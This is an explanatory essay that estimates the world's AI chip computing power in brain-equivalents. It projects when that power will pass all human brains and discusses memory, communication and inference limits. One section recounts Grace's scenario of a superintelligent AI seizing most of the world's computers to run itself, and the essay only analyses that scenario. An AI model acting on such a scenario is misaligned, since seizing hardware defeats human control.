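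The hardware added in a year reflects both prices and spending. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates come to 2.7, 3.0 and 3.9 million H100-equivalents for the first three quarters of 2025. For the fourth, a chart on a data-graphics site, Voronoi's *Ranked*, gives Nvidia 2.96 million and 65.5% of the total, so the total was 2.96 ÷ 0.655 ≈ 4.5 million. Altogether:

- 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.9 + 4.5 ≈ 14 million H100-equivalents
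- 14 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2.8 × 10^22 operations per second

Kurzweil's forecast of 10^26 a year is about 3,600 times higher. If yearly additions kept growing 2.5-fold each year, they would reach that level after ln 3,600 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 years, in 2034. That is only slightly later than the early 2030s, when he expected it, even though computing power is now hundreds of times more expensive than his formula predicted.

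AI Impacts also criticized Kurzweil for comparing living brains with the hardware produced in a year rather than with all the hardware in existence. It thought the two hardware figures would be fairly similar if hardware lasts only a few years. This holds for AI chips, since the world bought 14 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and had about 20 million by the end of that year. At 2.5-fold annual growth, this difference moves the date when computers exceed all human brains by about five months.

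### Calculating the crossover date

The crossover date is the date at which the world's computing stock equals the brain estimate multiplied by the human population. If the stock grows by the same factor every year:

years to crossover = ln(population × brain estimate ÷ stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The latest estimate of the world's total computing capacity is 8 × 10^22 operations per second, for autumn 2026. If each of eight billion human brains performs 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's estimate, their total is 8 × 10^24, a hundred times as much. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that total in ln 100 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 5.0 years, in late 2031. The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates, and for growth of 25% a year, the rate Grace usually assumed in projecting the world's hardware from 2015.

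| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Humanity's total ÷ stock | Crossover at 2.5-fold growth | Crossover at 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 10 | 2029 | 2037 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 100 | 2031 | 2047 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 1,000 | 2034 | 2057 |
| 10^18 (AI Impacts' median) | 100,000 | 2039 | 2078 |
| 10^25 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^12 | 2056 | 2150 |

Starting from the end-of-2025 figure of 4 × 10^22 gives the same years in the 2.5-fold column, because the stock has doubled in the nine months since, and growth of 2.5-fold a year also gives about a doubling in nine months (2.5^0.75 ≈ 2). This match is weak support for the growth rate, since one of the three calculations behind the autumn figure assumed that rate.

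If the brain estimate is ten times higher, the crossover comes about 2.5 years later at the faster growth rate (ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5) and about 10 years later at the slower one (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.25). At the faster rate, Carlsmith's central range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore puts the crossover between autumn 2026 and late 2036. With 25% growth, the top of that range puts it in 2068.

Kurzweil used the same reasoning to defend his forecast. He wrote that the Singularity would come only about eight years later if his brain estimate were a thousand times too low, and about 21 years later if it were a billion times too low. The eight-year delay is about right for growth of 2.5-fold a year, at which a thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years. At 25% a year, the same increase takes 31 years.

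Errors in the other quantities have much less effect. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the crossover would come nine months later if the stock were half as large. Counting 32-bit operations instead of eight-bit ones would cut the stock to about a quarter and delay the crossover by a year and a half. Including phones, personal computers and the other devices missing from the count would make the crossover earlier.

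### How long can 2.5-fold growth last?

The 2.5-fold rate, which has held since 2024, is the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, not in the total stock. Epoch AI found that this quarterly figure grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from a single trend fitted to all sales since 2022, was 3.3-fold (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). At that rate, the crossover for a 10^15 brain would come in 2030, about a year sooner than at the 2.5-fold rate.

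The stock of computing capacity and the annual additions to it grow at the same rate only if the additions have been growing steadily for some time. In 2025 the additions grew 2.7-fold and the stock tripled, according to Epoch AI. If sales stopped growing, their growth rates would quickly diverge. At the current pace, the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including about 30 million sold that year. Selling another 30 million in 2027 would raise the stock by 60%, but selling 30 million more in 2028 would raise it by only 38%.

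Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Growth in shipments of Google's chips shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. That is 2.5 times Epoch's estimate of 0.8 million for the third quarter of 2025.

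The harder limit is money. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so for additions to grow 2.5-fold, spending must grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9. Starting from about 1% of world output in 2026, and ignoring growth in the world economy, spending on AI would reach:

- 7% of world output in 2029, the crossover year for a brain of 10^14
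- about a quarter in 2031, the crossover year for 10^15
- more than all of it in 2034, the crossover year for 10^16

The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending a little more slowly, by about 70% a year, but even that would raise AI's share to 1.7^5 ≈ 14% by 2031. They already spend most of their operating profits on this investment, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that the rapid growth will continue after 2026. The leading AI companies' computing power has been growing about 4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that once these companies use most of the world's AI chips, keeping up that pace would require total spending to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

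If spending instead stayed at its 2026 level, better chips alone would raise yearly additions by 30% a year, from 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 39 million in 2027 and 51 million in 2028. Matching eight billion brains of 10^15 takes 8 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 4 billion H100-equivalents. The stock would pass that in about 2040 if no chips were retired, and somewhat later if old ones were. For a brain of 10^14 the date would be about 2032, and for 10^16 about 2049. These last two dates are 17 years apart, compared with five years under the 2.5-fold trend.

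## What does the number of brain-equivalents say about machine intelligence?

A count of brain-equivalents measures how much arithmetic the world's chips can do. Any conclusion about machine intelligence requires a further assumption, such as that AI will use hardware about as efficiently as a brain does. We can now test that assumption against working AI systems, but the results vary widely depending on what is measured. By Moravec's figures, a single H100 chip has the speed of 20 brains but less than a thousandth of one brain's memory.

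### Three uses and their premises

Grace's projection began as a question about a common AI takeover scenario, in which a newly superintelligent AI seizes most of the world's computers and runs its own software on them. The AI's gain would depend on how much hardware exists and how efficiently the AI can turn it into intelligence. Nobody had built a general AI by 2016, so nobody could measure this efficiency, and Grace assumed it would equal the brain's. With the median brain estimate, all the hardware of 2016 would have provided only as many extra minds as a project could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. Grace thought this would be impressive but would not dwarf everything else in the world. Dividing the computing power of the AI chips of autumn 2026 by the same estimate gives 80,000 minds, about the staff of a large company, while using Carlsmith's estimate gives 80 million,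 about the population of a large country.

The comparison also appears in arguments about the welfare of digital minds. If computing capacity is a fair guide to how much welfare a population of minds can have, artificial minds could matter morally as much as humanity once the world's hardware exceeds all human brains. But the brain estimates are based on matching what a brain does or copying its machinery, and Carlsmith explicitly left consciousness out. The premise also implies, oddly, that a chip that forecasts the weather would count for as much as an equally powerful chip that runs a mind, and that a programmer who made a digital mind run on half the hardware would halve its moral importance.

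Kurzweil's argument depended on a different premise, that the software would arrive in time. He wrote that "hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, researchers were already quickly turning brain data into working models, and both the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. He concluded that understanding of the brain would grow exponentially too.

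Critics such as Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that understanding grows so fast. AI Impacts added that Kurzweil never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with that of hardware, so his argument shows that software will improve quickly but not that it will be ready by a given date. Nobody had faithfully simulated the roundworm *C. elegans* by 2020, which supports the critics. However, developers built much of today's AI software by training neural networks on huge amounts of text without first working out how the brain handles language, so slow progress in neuroscience did not hold them back.

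### Speed without memory

Moravec estimated the brain's memory as well as its speed. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which makes 10^14 bytes, or one byte for every operation per second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to GMI Cloud, a company that rents out AI chips. Against Moravec's two figures, one H100 is:

- by speed, 2 × 10^15 ÷ 10^14 = 20 brains
- by memory, 8 × 10^10 ÷ 10^14 = 1/1,250 of a brain

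The 40 million H100-equivalents of autumn 2026 match 800 million brains by speed but about 32,000 by memory, a 25,000-fold difference. The memory count is somewhat higher in practice because newer chips have more memory for their speed. Disks could cheaply hold the data that doesn't fit in the chips' memory, but the chips would be idle most of the time while it loaded.

Memory matters most when the minds being run differ from one another. A group of 1,250 H100s could hold the memory of one brain and would have the speed of 25,000 brains. If each copy needed little memory of its own, the group could run thousands of copies of one person, but it would not have enough memory to add a different person. Humanity consists of eight billion people with different memories, and counting brain-equivalents by speed leaves out the memory needed to hold them all.

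### Communication

A computer also has to move data between its parts, which takes time and wiring that a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on a benchmark of this data movement, traversed edges per second (TEPS). The computer stores a large random network of points and links, starts at one point and works outwards until it has followed every link. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

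A brain can't run the test. But its neurons form a network too, and a signal that crosses a synapse is roughly like a step along a link:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × (0.1 to 2) spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second

In November 2014 the highest-scoring computer, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13, which is between 1/28 of a brain and 1.3 brains.

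The top of the range for the brain's communication is about 36 times the bottom, while the FLOP/s estimates that AI Impacts collected differ by a factor of more than 300 billion. Communication is easier to estimate because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, whereas nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Carlsmith started from almost the same multiplication, but then had to decide whether each spike counts as 1 FLOP or 100.

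AI Impacts treats the result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate neurons' connections and firing. The estimate leaves out signals within a neuron and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step in the benchmark. The benchmark's networks are also much sparser than the brain, with about 32 links per point compared with several thousand per neuron. AI Impacts expected these differences to matter little but had not checked them all. It measured communication because it suspected that communication, more than computation, limits what a brain can do. It estimated that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals.

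### What limits a working AI system

Memory and communication also limit the chips that run today's AI. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates how well chips run trained models, based on memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that, on this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many eight-bit operations per second as the H100.

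The difference comes from the way a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does the calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked chips reads them in under a millisecond and can use each reading for all the users it is serving. It also has to store and read a separate record of each conversation so far. In Epoch AI's basic calculation for short requests, memory is the bottleneck until a rack serves about 870 users at once, and arithmetic is the bottleneck above that number.

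The records take about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent that has 128,000 tokens of work to keep track of needs about 4.5 gigabytes. Once the chips have stored the model itself, the room left for such agents is:

- eight linked H100s: 640 − 500 = 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 per chip, enough for about 4 agents each
- 72 linked GB300s: 20,700 − 500 = 20,200 gigabytes, or about 280 per chip, enough for about 62 agents each

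That is a 16-fold difference per chip. Epoch AI's index may use other models and settings, but the example shows that a chip can do far more work than one would expect from its arithmetic speed. Linking chips in larger groups can raise capacity per chip even without newer silicon. Nexithon Technologies notes that the GB300 in groups of 72 has 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300 in groups of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon.

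Li found 4.6-fold growth in the capacity for running agents. This outpaced the 2.6-fold growth in eight-bit capacity because buyers have been installing more of these newer chips.

A separate benchmark shows a similar gap. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a test that replays the recorded work of coding agents and finds how many of them a system can run at once before they become too slow. Nvidia's GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip and its older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so each agent took up:

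- on the H200, 2 × 10^15 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second
- on the GB300, 5 × 10^15 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 9 × 10^13 operations per second

By Carlsmith's estimate, an agent on the older chip used more than one brain's worth of computing, and an agent on the newer chip used less than a tenth of a brain's worth. The operations per agent differed 16-fold between two chips from the same company, so they are unlikely to match a figure taken from biology except by coincidence.

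### How much computing does an AI use?

The arithmetic of writing text is easy to estimate. For every token, each active parameter (one that the model uses for that token) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes ten tokens a second therefore needs:

10^11 × 2 × 10 = 2 × 10^12 operations per second

Ten tokens a second is about seven words a second, so this model writes faster than people talk. It uses 1/50 of the computing power in Moravec's estimate for the brain and 1/500 of that in Carlsmith's. The world's whole stock of computing power in autumn 2026 would be enough for 8 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 40 billion such streams of text, or five for every person alive. By Carlsmith's estimate, the same hardware equals 80 million brains.

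No real system comes near that number of streams, because the chips also have to process the user's text, refer back to the conversation and wait for data from memory. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and got the best match when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. It estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate between 500 million tokens a second (for requests of 128,000 tokens) and 20 billion (for requests of 8,000) with Kimi K2.6. Shared equally, that would give every person on Earth between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month.

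Epoch AI assumed that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, so the chips could serve at most 14 million to 570 million users at once. The chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time, or 8 million H100-equivalents. That equals the computing power of 16 million brains, if each brain performs 10^15 operations per second.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the number of AI copies directly for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. By the end of 2027, the leading AI company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Dean expected such a company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so the copies would use about a million, mostly in chips specialised for running models. The hardware forecast has held up so far. Dean predicted a world stock of 18 million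 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's data imply. The number of copies is much less certain because it depends on large gains in software efficiency.

The table compares these estimates with the number of brains the same hardware equals if one brain performs 10^15 operations per second. The figure for coding agents is the benchmark result of 57.5 agents per chip multiplied by the 1.5 million GB300s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

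| Estimate | Brain-equivalents | AIs running at once | Operations per second for each AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of writing alone, autumn 2026 | 80 million | 40 billion | 2 × 10^12 |
| Epoch AI, short requests, end of 2025 | 16 million | 570 million | 3 × 10^13 |
| Epoch AI, long requests, end of 2025 | 16 million | 14 million | 10^15 |
| Coding agents on GB300s, end of 2025 | 7.5 million | 86 million | 9 × 10^13 |
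| Dean, end of 2027 | 2 million | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | 2 × 10^15 |

Except for the first row, the figures in the last column fall between 10^13 and 10^16, inside Carlsmith's range for a brain. We can't conclude much from this, because a stream of tokens is not a unit of human work. A model may write thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance, and may take a minute to draft a report that would take a person all day.

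The number of AIs also depends on how operators run the hardware. According to Nexithon Technologies, one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can serve 1,536 requests at once at about 32 tokens a second each. The same type of rack serving only five requests gives each of them 161 tokens a second. Better software and storage also raise the total output. Eight chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour when the companies WEKA and Nebius kept the chips' earlier work in shared storage instead of having them redo it.

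### Testing abilities directly

Testing machines on tasks is an easier way to find out what they can do, and it doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds about half the time.

In direct tests, AI models do very well at some tasks and fall short at others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the images came from models released since 2025, compared with about 71% for early models from the company Midjourney. In November 2026, however, Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.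 The number of brain-equivalents could not have predicted either result, because it depends only on the hardware and stays the same whichever task a model attempts.

### The brain as a reference point

Grace defended the comparison modestly, arguing that the brain is a working example of general intelligence, so its efficiency must lie in the range at which hardware can produce intelligent behaviour, and one data point is better than none. This was a good argument in 2016, when the only alternative was to guess. It is weaker for language models and agents now that engineers can measure how much hardware these systems use.

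The argument still holds for kinds of AI that nobody has built. Grace's clearest case was brain emulation, which might need roughly as much computing as the brain it copies. The high estimates of the brain's computing power are the relevant ones for emulations. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the chips of autumn 2026 could run 80,000 emulated people if simplified spiking neurons were enough (10^18 FLOP/s each), or eight if the emulation had to include the cells' electrical behaviour (10^22 FLOP/s each).

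The brain is known to use about 20 watts, so machines can also be compared with it by power use, without estimating how many operations it performs. In the coding benchmark, the GB300 supported 61,400 agents per megawatt and the H200 supported 2,600, or about 16 watts and 385 watts per agent. A coding agent on the GB300, the newer chip, therefore uses slightly less power than a brain, although it does only a small part of what a brain does.
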